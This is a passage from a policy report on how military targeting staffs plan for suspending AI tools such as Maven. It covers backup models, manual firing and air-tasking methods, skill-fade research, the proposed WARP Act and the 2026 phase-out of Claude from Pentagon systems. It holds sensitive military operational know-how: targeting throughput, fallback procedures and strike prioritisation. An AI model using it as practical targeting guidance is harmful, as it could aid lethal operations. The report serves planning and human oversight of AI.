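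| Emergency | Patrols, artillery observers and radar crews report by radio; a clerk keeps a paper log | 2 | Covers only what they can see or detect |

A second model is an attractive alternate because it is fast, but it may fail for the same reason as the first. Both may read the same tampered feed. Their developers may have trained them on the same pictures, few of which showed snow. They may be adaptations of the same model, or one developer may have trained its model on the other's output. Shelby points out that a few firms supply the most capable models, so organisations can come to share a dependence that none of them can see on its own.

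If each model misses a quarter of the launchers in snow and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same launcher about 6 per cent of the time. If snow causes the same mistakes in both, that figure could rise to 25 per cent, at which point the second model would find no launchers that the first had missed. The staff can roughly judge which case is closer by running the alternate on saved images that the main detector got wrong.

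The plan should therefore state which means to skip for each trigger. If the main supplier has cut off its service, the second model is a good backup, provided it runs on systems the supplier does not control. Until someone has tested the second model, the cell should respond to snow or a corrupted feed by going straight to searching by eye, using a different feed if the first is corrupted.

The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), a bill known as the WARP Act, would have the Pentagon assess military training for degraded-mode operations, including the adequacy of PACE planning. The bill's definition of degraded-mode operations covers AI that is compromised or only partly working, but its definition of PACE planning mentions only primary systems that "become unavailable". A unit that copied the second definition could end up with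 a plan that covers outages but not a model that keeps giving wrong answers.

### Maps, voices and firing charts

When a command post has no digital picture, its staff draws units, targets and boundaries on a transparent overlay on top of a paper map. Paper matters most when the whole platform is off. In *'Old-school way' in a high-tech environment* (Wang, 2019), an Army Reserve master sergeant remembers starting out with "analog maps, radios, telephones, and runners" and with status boards that soldiers filled in by hand.

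It is too late to start drawing a paper map once the digital system is off. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2025) recommends updating the command post's picture constantly as reports arrive, so that the staff can move from AFATDS to the paper map without interruption. It warns that neglecting this can lead to incorrect firing orders and even fire on friendly troops. Keeping both the digital and paper pictures current is a lot of work, and many staffs don't do it. According to the U.S. Army's *Winning with Sustainment*, support battalion staffs exercising at JMRC, an American training centre in Germany, often tracked the battle only digitally, with vital information on spreadsheets, shared drives and phones. The draft Maven manual allows a printed target list to be up to 24 hours old, though on the first day in Iran a list that old could have been about a thousand targets behind.

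The advantage of a paper log after a suspension is that someone has to write each entry, and the form can have required fields for who found the target, when and by what means. Nobody has to reconstruct these details later from software records.

Voice reporting is slow, and messages can change on the way. In May 2025 the Missouri Air National Guard's 139th Operations Group spent four days working through a simulated attack on its internet, GPS and phones. Task & Purpose's *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack* describes runners carrying sticky notes half a mile across the base with a transport aircraft's take-off details. Ground crews used smoke to warn pilots that the enemy had reached the drop zone. The group kept flying, but the pilot who planned the exercise said that simple exchanges took much longer and that even a take-off time could change as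 people passed it on. The article gives no count of such errors. The rest of the base did not take part, so the exercise is also weak evidence of how a whole base would manage.

Having the listener read a message back catches many of these mistakes, and some messages should be read back every time. Under the draft manual, artillery officers are not to rely on the last boundaries they saw on Maven's screen when the system is down. Before anyone fires near one of those boundaries, they must confirm it by voice with the headquarters that drew it.

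The guns depend on Maven less than one might expect because AFATDS, which works out how to aim them, runs separately. If AFATDS also fails, crews can take fire missions by radio and do the calculations by hand. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *FM 6-40/MCWP 3-1.6.19*, an older manual, sets out the method step by step. In outline, a soldier plots the gun and the target on a chart, measures the distance and direction between them, and looks up in printed tables the barrel angle that will carry a shell that far. The crew then corrects for the weather and any difference in height. *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019) reports that the Army's artillery school had renewed its emphasis on these methods.

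*FM 6-50, MCWP 3-1.6.23*, another older manual, also allows a battery's operations centre to take over the calculations from its fire direction centre, using a small computer or manual gunnery. None of this finds a target, so a battery that shoots accurately by hand still needs someone to locate the launcher and check that it isn't a timber lorry.

### Air tasking by hand

Air strikes already follow a slow and largely manual timetable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how American staffs produce an air tasking order, the instructions for 24 hours of flying. Work begins 72 hours before that period. The staff spends 12 hours on objectives, 24 on developing and ranking targets, 30 on choosing weapons and assigning aircraft, and six on writing the order, with some overlap. They found no AI system that manages the whole cycle. Suspending AI would therefore probably slow the work on targets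 much more than the other steps.

The slow cycle gives the staff time to catch mistakes. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day begins, so a doubtful detection that reaches the list tonight cannot lead to a planned air strike for at least a day and a half. Artillery may be only minutes from attacking a target, so the cell should recheck artillery targets first. But the slow cycle also makes late changes hard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two writers saw General Tommy Franks grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen existing targets that had suddenly become urgent.

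Squadrons can keep flying for a while without hearing from headquarters. Moody Air Force Base's *Moody AFB demonstrates airpower sustainment without communication during Mosaic Tiger 26-1* describes a discussion among unit leaders during a November 2025 exercise. One said the squadron could operate for three days on a published tasking order. Another explained that it would then work from orders that gave only broad intent and arrange the details with neighbouring units.

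Three days may be optimistic, because on the timetable above a finished order appears only 12 hours before its flying day. A squadron that lost contact would have between 12 and 36 hours of detailed instructions, unless its headquarters published further ahead. If the problem is a faulty detector, following the published order means attacking targets that the detector found, so the order should show which targets a person has independently confirmed.

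The 618th's drill gives a better idea of how manual control feels in practice. The centre manages about 134 sorties a day, or one every 11 minutes. With the computers off, staff found the next day's missions on slides and printouts left from routine briefings. They tracked flights on a whiteboard and telephoned bases for the status of each departure. By 13:00 there had been no major problems, but crews were about to wake up without the papers that give them weather, routes and clearances. One team had kept its computers to run the "no-fail" missions, which was prudent but meant the drill did not test manual control of the most important flights. Air Force Times gives no figures for late or mistaken sorties.

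### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known estimate of what a staff can do by hand comes from Probasco's comparison of 20 people using AI at XVIII Airborne Corps with the 2,000 who did the same work in 2003. Taken literally, it means that the same 20 people working by hand would produce 1 per cent of the output, or 10 targets a day instead of 1,000.

This is only a rough guide, partly because it isn't clear who the 2,000 were. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" that many staff, which need not mean they all belonged to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the invasion, gives 1,966 people for the entire air operations centre in Saudi Arabia on 21 March 2003. The two numbers are close, which suggests, but does not prove, that the 2,000 were the staff of the whole centre, including people who planned refuelling or managed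 airspace. If so, far fewer people worked on urgent targets, and Maven saved less labour than the ratio implies.

The outputs don't match either. In 30 days the centre ran 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, a category limited to leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other targets that came up at short notice, or about 28 missions a day in total. It would be impressive for 20 people to match that, but it would not show that they could handle 1,000 targets a day. That figure comes from Iran, where many staffs shared the work. If the 2,000 does include the whole centre, its output should also include the rest of the air campaign, which struck about 19,900 aim points in the same 30 days.

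Other published ratios are quite different. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It also cites an anonymous official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain.

| Basis of the estimate | Targets a day by hand, if the AI-assisted staff handles 1,000 |
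|---|---|
| 20 people doing the work of 2,000 | 10 |
| Tenfold gain from computer vision and fivefold from language models | 20 |
| Tenfold gain over the years before Maven | 100 |
| Imaginary cell that loses only its detector (8 an hour instead of 40) | 200 |

The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest, partly because the ratios measure different losses. A staff that loses one function keeps its shared map, messages and data links, which account for some of the gain. A staff that loses the whole platform may do worse than the 2003 staff did, because fewer of its people have ever done the work by hand. Output also doesn't fall in proportion to staff numbers, because a nomination needs people to find the target, vet it, review its legality and approve it. A team missing any one of them may produce no nominations.

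A unit can measure its own ratio in an afternoon. The cell works through two hours of recorded data with the AI, then a different two hours of similar difficulty without it, and someone compares the number of nominations and errors. Until the unit has done this, the commander should plan on the lower estimates, since it is easier to add targets to a plan than to deal with unprocessed ones mid-attack.

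### What to drop, when to add people and when to pause

Suppose the imaginary cell expects 160 requests over the next four hours and can handle 32. Ten concern launchers or guns that threaten friendly troops, and 16 concern vehicles that will have moved by noon. The other 134 concern depots, buildings and bridges that will still be there tomorrow. The cell should take the 26 urgent requests, keep six places for emergencies, and tell the other requesters that their targets will have to wait. A request to strike a bridge should move up the list if an enemy column is about to cross it.

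Postponing whole categories of targets is safer than doing a little less work on every target, because a hurried staff is likely to skimp on work that produces no visible result, such as the no-strike check or the lawyer's questions. The staff should keep those checks as long as possible and can drop routine briefings and slides first, although this will free few analysts.

Extra people help only if the suspension lasts long enough. Suppose four analysts each produce two nominations an hour, and one of them spends two hours briefing two newcomers, who then work at half speed. The cell loses four nominations during the briefing and the newcomers take another two hours to make them up, so it gains nothing for the first four hours. Calling in the sleeping shift works at once but leaves nobody rested for the night, so it suits a short crisis. If the suspension is likely to last beyond a shift,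 the chief should ask higher headquarters in the first hour for more analysts. Even after a large expansion, some staff may not be fully prepared. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had 672 people before the 2003 war and nearly three times as many by its opening days, but only about 43 per cent had formal training for the work.

The commander should consider pausing the operation when the mission needs more than the staff can produce by hand. Say a river crossing depends on finding and hitting 20 enemy guns in the two hours before it starts. Working by hand at 8 nominations an hour, the cell can nominate at most 16. The commander can delay the crossing, choose a narrower stretch of river that fewer guns can reach, or find aircraft to cover the shortfall. Once half the force is across, stopping may be more dangerous than going on. The plan should therefore set a minimum targeting rate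 for each phase and name the points at which the force can safely halt.

### Incoming fire

Automated missile defence may have no manual substitute. A missile travelling at 2 kilometres a second covers its last 60 kilometres in 30 seconds. An observer would use most of that time reading out a position, waiting for someone to repeat it and asking for permission to fire. This lack of time is the argument for the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis.

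These weapons run on their own software, so suspending a function in Maven need not affect them. USAREUR-AF describes Maven's air picture as a supplement and tells staff not to decide to fire based on it alone. A commander should still check before the operation that the defence does not depend on something the cell might suspend, such as a model that filters alerts to the crews.

Shooting back at the guns that fired is less of a problem because the staff usually has minutes rather than seconds. Under the draft manual's procedure for a Maven outage, the radar crew reports by voice where the shells came from, the officer who coordinates artillery approves the return fire by voice, and AFATDS passes the mission to the guns.

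Level 1 needs an exception for missile warnings. People should take shelter on an unconfirmed alert, because a ten-minute check would come too late. Before firing at the object, however, the crew should use whatever time it has to confirm what the object is, because Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

If the warning model fails, a person would be too slow to take over its job. The fallback has to be another system that works in seconds, such as a second radar with separate software, or protection that needs no warning, such as bunkers and wide spacing between units. If the force has neither, the commander must either keep using the doubtful model or move people out of range. Switching the model off and leaving everyone in place would usually be worse than either option.

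## Keeping manual skills usable

The imaginary cell's fallback of 8 nominations an hour depends on analysts who can find a launcher without the AI's yellow box. After a year of accepting and rejecting boxes, they may no longer be able to. This loss of proficiency in a task that a person no longer practises is called skill fade. A headquarters can easily overlook it because output stays high until someone suspends the AI.

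### What people lose first

Researchers usually measure skill fade by testing people at the end of training and again after weeks or months without practice. They compare speed and accuracy, or count the hours of retraining people need to get back to standard. Retraining usually takes less time than the original course, which helps a unit that has a week's warning but not one whose detector fails suddenly.

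*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 papers. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person then did worse than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. People retained physical skills better than mental ones, and skills that reward speed better than those that demand accuracy. This is a concern for targeting staffs, whose work is mostly mental and has to be accurate. But many of the experiments taught people simple tasks in a laboratory, so the average decline is a poor forecast for an analyst with ten years' experience.

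The US Army's recall of about 20,000 reservists for the Gulf War in 1991 was an unplanned test of how long military skills last without practice. *Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up* (Wisher, Sabol and colleagues, 1991) found that most of the loss in job knowledge came within six months of leaving the Army, while shooting skills lasted about ten months. These soldiers had gone back to civilian life. An analyst who uses Maven still looks at images and reports every day and should lose less, so the order in which skills faded probably applies better to analysts than the number of months.

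Airline pilots are closer to the analyst's position because they keep doing the job while automation does part of it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. However, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots on a manual approach and found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew it less accurately.

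The mental tasks in Casner's experiment have equivalents in a headquarters, although hand-flying has no real one. A staff officer may still remember how to fill in the nomination form but have lost the habit of keeping the whole battle in mind, because Maven's map has always shown it.

### Endoscopists without their AI

The study cited most often on this subject comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by drawing a box around anything suspicious, much as Maven does with vehicles. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three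 months before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 6-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large.

If the cell's manual output also fell by about a fifth, it would drop from 8 nominations an hour to a little over 6. This is only an illustration, because the medical figure counts patients with at least one adenoma, not the share of adenomas that doctors found.

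The study was observational, and something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. They also found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of the later examinations that used AI, which is below the rate before they had the tool. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex and still found a drop, but they could not adjust for everything.

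If the effect is real, ordinary skill fade does not explain it very well, because these doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and still did nearly half of their procedures without AI throughout the later period. Perhaps they had come to expect the AI's box and searched less carefully when none could appear. For a targeting cell, that would mean that an occasional hour of manual work is not enough, and that analysts also need to know how many launchers they missed.

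Searching for adenomas resembles an analyst's search for vehicles more closely than any task in the aviation studies does. It is much less like legal review or choosing weapons, and it differs from the vehicle search in that an enemy may try to hide its vehicles.

### People with no earlier skill to return to

All of these studies tested people who had once been able to do the job by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors will not have. An officer who learns targeting on Maven at staff college and then uses it in every posting has no manual targeting skills to refresh when someone suspends the detector.

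Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, and the assisted group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Within the assisted group, those who asked for explanations did better than those who mostly had the assistant write the code. The experiment took place in a single session and involved no images, maps or time pressure from an enemy, so it can't show what an analyst will know after a year of assisted work. It suggests, however, that people can complete work with AI without learning how to do it.

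A cell can also lose its manual skills through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a third of its 20 people leave at random each year, and every replacement has worked only with Maven. After three years, about six of the original 20 would remain. A commander who checked in the first year whether the cell could work by hand would have to check again in the third.

Newcomers need to learn the manual method before they get a Maven account, or at least before they use its detections. A refresher for someone who searched images by eye in 2020 will go too fast for them. The cell should also record newcomers' results separately, since a good average can come from two veterans who are due to leave in June.

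### The WARP Act

Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced the WARP Act on 4 June 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. In a press release from Kelly's office, *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, Cotton said that military advantage will depend on using AI as much as possible and on whether forces can "adapt and execute when AI systems fail".

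The bill would have the Pentagon begin a study of AI's effects on essential military skills by 1 August 2027, under a senior official. It covers decision support tools by name. The U.S. Senate text requires the researchers to:

- measure how well people do a task before they start using AI
- track changes while they use it routinely
- test them when it is removed or unavailable
- measure how long they take to get back to their earlier standard
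- identify what helps them keep the skill.

The study would have to review training and PACE planning and identify the jobs most at risk. A first report would be due a year after the bill became law, and results from long-term studies after three years.

The WARP Act proposal moved quickly at first. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its 2027 defense bill lists a required assessment of AI's effects on "essential warfighter skills". The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the committee reported on 15 June, has a section 1649 with the same title as the WARP Act's main section. The wording may differ, and the baseline test is the most important provision to check for. Another section would require an assessment of how a generative AI platform affects "workforce acumen". It is not yet confirmed whether the December compromise text from the House of Representatives keeps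 the skills assessment, so it is too early to describe the WARP Act as law.

The bill's sponsors want the Pentagon to find out which jobs are most vulnerable, how fast skills fade in them, and how long recovery takes. They also suggest that researchers develop standard measures that all the services could use. Some units may have unpublished figures, but a three-year study would make little sense if the Pentagon already had good answers across the force. A planner who needs to know how often an image analyst should practise will probably have to work it out locally.

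The baseline will be difficult to get because nobody can now test Maven's existing users as they were before they started using it. Researchers could compare them with staff who do the same work without AI, as the bill also proposes, but units that still work without AI in 2027 may differ in other ways. New recruits can take a test before using the AI, but most would do badly at a job they have never done, and "time to recover" does not apply to them because they have no earlier skill to regain.

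The timetable is also awkward. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first report would be due in December 2027, possibly less than five months after the study began. The long-term results would arrive at the end of 2029. Because a new model comes out every month or two, staff would be using very different software by then. The findings on unpractised skills should stay useful longer than findings about a particular model.

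Even if passed in full, the bill would order research and recommendations but would not require any unit to practise manual skills. A headquarters could wait three years for the results while having nobody able to search an image by eye.

### Which skills to keep

A skill needs regular practice if the unit would need it sooner than people could relearn it. A suspension comes without warning, so analysts must always be ready to search images by eye. Merging unit reports in a spreadsheet does not need regular practice, because the task can wait the morning it takes someone to relearn it.

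The Army Research Institute developed an aid for this choice in the 1980s. It scores a task using ten questions, including how many steps the task has, whether they must follow a fixed order, whether each step gives a cue to the next, and whether soldiers have written instructions beside them. The score predicts what share of soldiers will still be able to do the task after a given number of months without practice. It works best for set procedures, such as calling in a fire mission, and much less well for judgments, such as whether a shape under snow is a launcher. Written instructions are also a cheap remedy, since a card on the desk can replace much of what soldiers would otherwise have to remember.

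The table makes the choice for the imaginary cell. The ratings are judgements, and exercise results should replace them.

| Skill | Harm if nobody has it | How hard to recover | What the cell does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching images by eye | Launchers go unseen | Hard: weeks of practice | Every analyst practises weekly |
| Judging a target from several sources | A lorry or a clinic gets hit | Hard, and some newcomers never learned it | Weekly cases with the AI output hidden |
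| Matching weapons to targets | Delay, or the wrong weapon | Moderate | Fires officers practise every quarter |
| Passing and reading back a fire mission by voice | Shells land in the wrong place | Easy with a card | Card on the desk, used in every exercise |
| Merging supply reports by hand | A late fuel forecast | Easy: a morning | Keep a blank form; no practice |
| Making briefing slides without AI | Almost none | Easy | Let it go |

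The US Navy's experience with celestial navigation is a useful precedent. Officers once found a ship's position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant. The Naval Academy dropped its full course in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it pointless. In 2015 it brought back brief lessons rather than the full course, largely because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system. A sextant is accurate only to within a mile or two, compared with a few metres for GPS, but it is good enough for crossing an ocean and does not fail for the same reasons as GPS.

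A headquarters can copy that approach, but it may find it harder to revive a skill after a gap of nearly 20 years. Merchant navy officers had kept learning to use a sextant for their licences, so teachers and textbooks were still available, but hardly anyone outside the armed forces and intelligence agencies searches satellite images for camouflaged launchers. The precedent supports keeping a basic version of a skill, but it is a poor guide to how many people need to have it, because one officer with a sextant can navigate a whole ship while one analyst can search only a small part of a sector. Brief lessons also don't prove that a graduate could navigate by the stars five years later.

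### Setting a standard and switching the AI off

The cell needs a standard for both time and accuracy, because people can improve one by neglecting the other. Suppose a shift must start within 25 minutes of the order and produce 8 nominations an hour by hand, with no more than 3 per cent wrong. A two-hour exercise will show whether the shift is fast enough, but it is a poor test of accuracy. It yields only 16 nominations, and a shift that gets 10 per cent wrong still has a 19 per cent chance of making no mistakes in that many.

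Six exercises together give 96 nominations. If the limit is five errors, a shift with a true error rate of 3 per cent would pass about 93 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 10 per cent would pass about 7 per cent of the time. The exercise team also has to count the launchers that nobody nominated, because otherwise a cautious shift could pass by nominating only the obvious ones. To do this, the team should use recorded images whose contents it already knows.

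The first exercise should be announced so that people can learn the method. Later ones should surprise the shift, because staff who know the date will print the lists and look up the procedure the day before. The commander and the neighbouring units have to know the date. Another shift has to cover the real battle during the exercise, and everyone needs an agreed phrase that means a real emergency has ended the exercise.

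An instructor who opens the exercise by announcing that the AI is off has skipped the suspension order. The exercise should instead begin with planted errors on a separate copy of the system, so that somebody has to notice them and give the order. In some runs, the chief of the cell should be unreachable, so that the next person on the written list has to decide. The team then records these times for each run:

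1. from the first fault to the first order for independent confirmation
2. from that order to the chief's decision
3. from the decision to the last desk's reply in the roll call
4. from the decision to the first manual nomination
5. from the decision to a full hour at the required rate.

The exercise should time each stage separately, because a single total would hide where the delay occurred. If the cell takes 50 minutes to notice the fault and five to start searching manually, more practice with images will not help much. If the order to suspend goes out at once but the cell takes two hours to start searching, it has a skills problem. The exercise should continue through the restart to check that the function passes its tests before anyone returns it to use.

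Retraining should follow within days and deal with what went wrong. An analyst who missed launchers needs to see those images again with the answers, while one who was slow with the form may need only a better form. The team should record how many hours each person takes to get back to standard, the recovery figure the WARP Act's sponsors want. The results should not go into anyone's appraisal, or people will find ways to learn the date of the next surprise test.

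No published study shows how often image analysts need to practise. The cell could start with monthly exercises, then move to every two months and later every three, as long as both shifts keep meeting the standard. A shift that fails after a longer gap would return to the previous interval. Within about a year, the unit would have a rough retention curve for its own people. If a shift fails twice in a row even at monthly intervals, the dependency map should no longer show manual search as a working fallback.

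A unit that has lost its manual baseline for the detector can still record one for the next AI function. Browne and Bailey propose "human readiness" as one of five tests that a military AI system should pass before deployment. It covers whether users understand what the system can and cannot do, and whether procedures exist for using its output. A timed trial of the same task without the AI would fit well under this test, and it is far easier to run before the new function arrives than afterwards.

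### What practice costs

The manual programme takes up little of the cell's working time but a much larger share of its training time. A two-hour exercise each month for all 20 people takes 40 hours, and half an hour of image practice a week for the eight analysts adds 16. Those 56 hours are less than 2 per cent of the cell's working time. If each person gets four hours of training a week, they are 17.5 per cent of the cell's 320 training hours a month.

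AI training competes with manual practice for those hours. Graham (2026) reports in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board is working on "very basic" AI training requirements. In *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, Stassis (2026) describes a RAND report which argues that the Air Force can use certificates to build AI skills over time. These demands are reasonable because analysts who understand a detector's weak points will catch more of its mistakes every day, while the manual skill may matter on only a few days a year.

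The two kinds of training overlap more than they appear to in the timetable. Spot checks in which an analyst searches an image before seeing the detector's marks also give practice in manual searching, so the cell should share them among all eight analysts. Since 2013 the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. Similarly, a targeting cell could have analysts search low-priority sectors without the detector on quiet nights.

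If the detector handles 40 recommendations an hour and people manage 8, money for wide searches is probably better spent on a second detector with different training data than on manual practice, since four analysts can't cover a theatre however much they practise. But someone still has to confirm the second detector's marks and decide which model is wrong when the two disagree. Both jobs require people who can read an image without help, which is a reason to train a few analysts well rather than drill everyone in every manual skill.

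Cells should drop some manual skills. If a commander would pause an operation rather than plan strikes by hand, practising the full manual process wastes time, and the cell should practise pausing instead. The commander should record that choice in writing and mark it "no fallback" on the dependency map, so that the next commander does not plan an operation that relies on a skill the cell has given up.

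## A forced withdrawal: removing Claude from US military systems in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to stop using products from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and gave the military six months to phase them out. Claude was by then part of Maven and many smaller tools, so the order tested whether a force can withdraw an AI component that its staffs rely on during operations.

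The withdrawal differed from a suspension in the field. Political leaders ordered it because of a dispute over contract terms, not a fault in the model. It applied across the government, and nobody planned a restart. In some ways this was easier than the snow case. Staffs had months to change over, and they had no new reason to doubt Claude's earlier output, so they didn't have to trace bad output through target lists.

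### From a contract clause to a removal order

Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. For a long time, Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion, gives the main dates. Anthropic's terms allowed national security work but prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Trump issued his order the next day. On 3 March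 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

The Pentagon had few ready replacements for Claude. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who said in mid-February that any break would need "an orderly replacement". Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that when the order came 12 days later, the only other company approved for classified settings was Elon Musk's xAI, which had received approval that week. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* adds that unnamed sources doubted whether xAI's model, Grok, was a like-for-like substitute. Google's and OpenAI's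 models were available only on unclassified systems. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that Palantir, which used Claude for its most sensitive military work, also had to find a new model.

### Fighting with the banned model

The air campaign against Iran began the day after the order, and the military kept using Claude. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relies on unnamed sources who spoke to CBS News. *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* (Tangermann) describes extensive use through Maven.

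On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed the dependence. He said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On that timetable, the military could not have started changing models until mid-April, after the 38 days of strikes that Kane and Chaudhry counted had ended around 6 April.

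The Pentagon was therefore calling Claude a risk to its systems while relying on it in combat. Officials may have worried more about later versions than about the one already installed, so the two positions may have been consistent. If a technical officer had discovered on 10 March that someone had tampered with Claude, a level 3 suspension would have stopped every function in Maven that used it, with the next model at least five weeks away. Staffs would have had to read the intelligence reports themselves, or leave many of them unread, in the second week of a major air campaign.

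Without Claude, users would still have had much of Maven, and its vision models would presumably have kept drawing yellow boxes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and one of the researchers behind the cadet experiment, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It was not connected to weapons.

Some organisations stopped sooner. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. The Corps did not move its units' situation reports onto Maven until July, so it probably had few Claude-based routines to rebuild. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that an investor told CNBC that ten companies in his firm's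 portfolio had stopped using Claude for defence work and were looking for a replacement. These companies risked losing contracts and did not have to keep an air campaign running while they switched.

### Excel, old prompts and new certificates

The fullest account of how the work changed is a Reuters report in Air Force Times, written while the orders were still spreading through the Pentagon. Most of its sources are anonymous. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel.

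Suppose an officer wants to know which units within 50 kilometres of a river crossing have less than two days' fuel. With a language model connected to the data, the officer types the question. Someone using Excel has to export the unit reports, work out each unit's distance from the crossing, filter for distance and fuel, and check that no unit has left a column blank. This might take half an hour, but a colleague can see which filters produced the answer, and the same filters will give the same answer again on the same data. If the fuel figures are in written paragraphs, filtering won't work and someone has to read them all. The official's account concerns queries of this sort and does not show that any targeting cell went back to manual work.

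Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of its software. An unnamed source close to Palantir similarly told Scientific American that swapping the model is simple but reworking what people have built around it is hard.

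That is plausible, because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. A prompt might tell the model to list every medical site mentioned in a report. If Claude included village clinics and the new model lists only hospitals, the software will show no error, and the clinic behind the wood will be missing from the file. Somebody has to test each prompt with the new model on reports with known contents before anyone relies on it.

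New software also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. An unnamed contractor said only that recertification could take months. By Saunders's estimate, a process that started with the March removal order would end between March and September 2027, well after the Pentagon's deadline. His estimate may be right for a whole new system but too long for a different model inside an approved platform. The Pentagon, which had a strong reason to hurry, can also waive some of its own requirements.

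### How much had moved by September

As the military looked for alternatives to Claude, generals and combatant commanders were calling small AI companies by April (Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models to replace Claude across its classified systems. On 31 August, officials announced that Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That portal serves unclassified work, so its list of models is weak evidence of what runs in Maven.

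On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

If Michael and Stanley were both right, and "months" means at least two, Maven changed models sometime between mid-April and early July, seven to 19 weeks after Trump's order. That is much faster than Saunders's estimate, but slower than the 30 days in which the Pentagon wants to adopt new models.

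Michael's figures need some care because he was speaking for one side of a lawsuit and didn't explain what the 90 per cent measured. If it was a share of systems, the last tenth could easily have contained the most difficult ones. The 180 days in the March order ran out on 2 September, so that tenth was either late or subject to a different deadline. The Air Force Research Laboratory had given contractors an earlier deadline of 1 September to remove Anthropic's products, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense and cited by TechNews, a Taiwanese outlet. Michael promised to finish by the end of the month, but it is not yet confirmed when the last classified system stopped using Claude.

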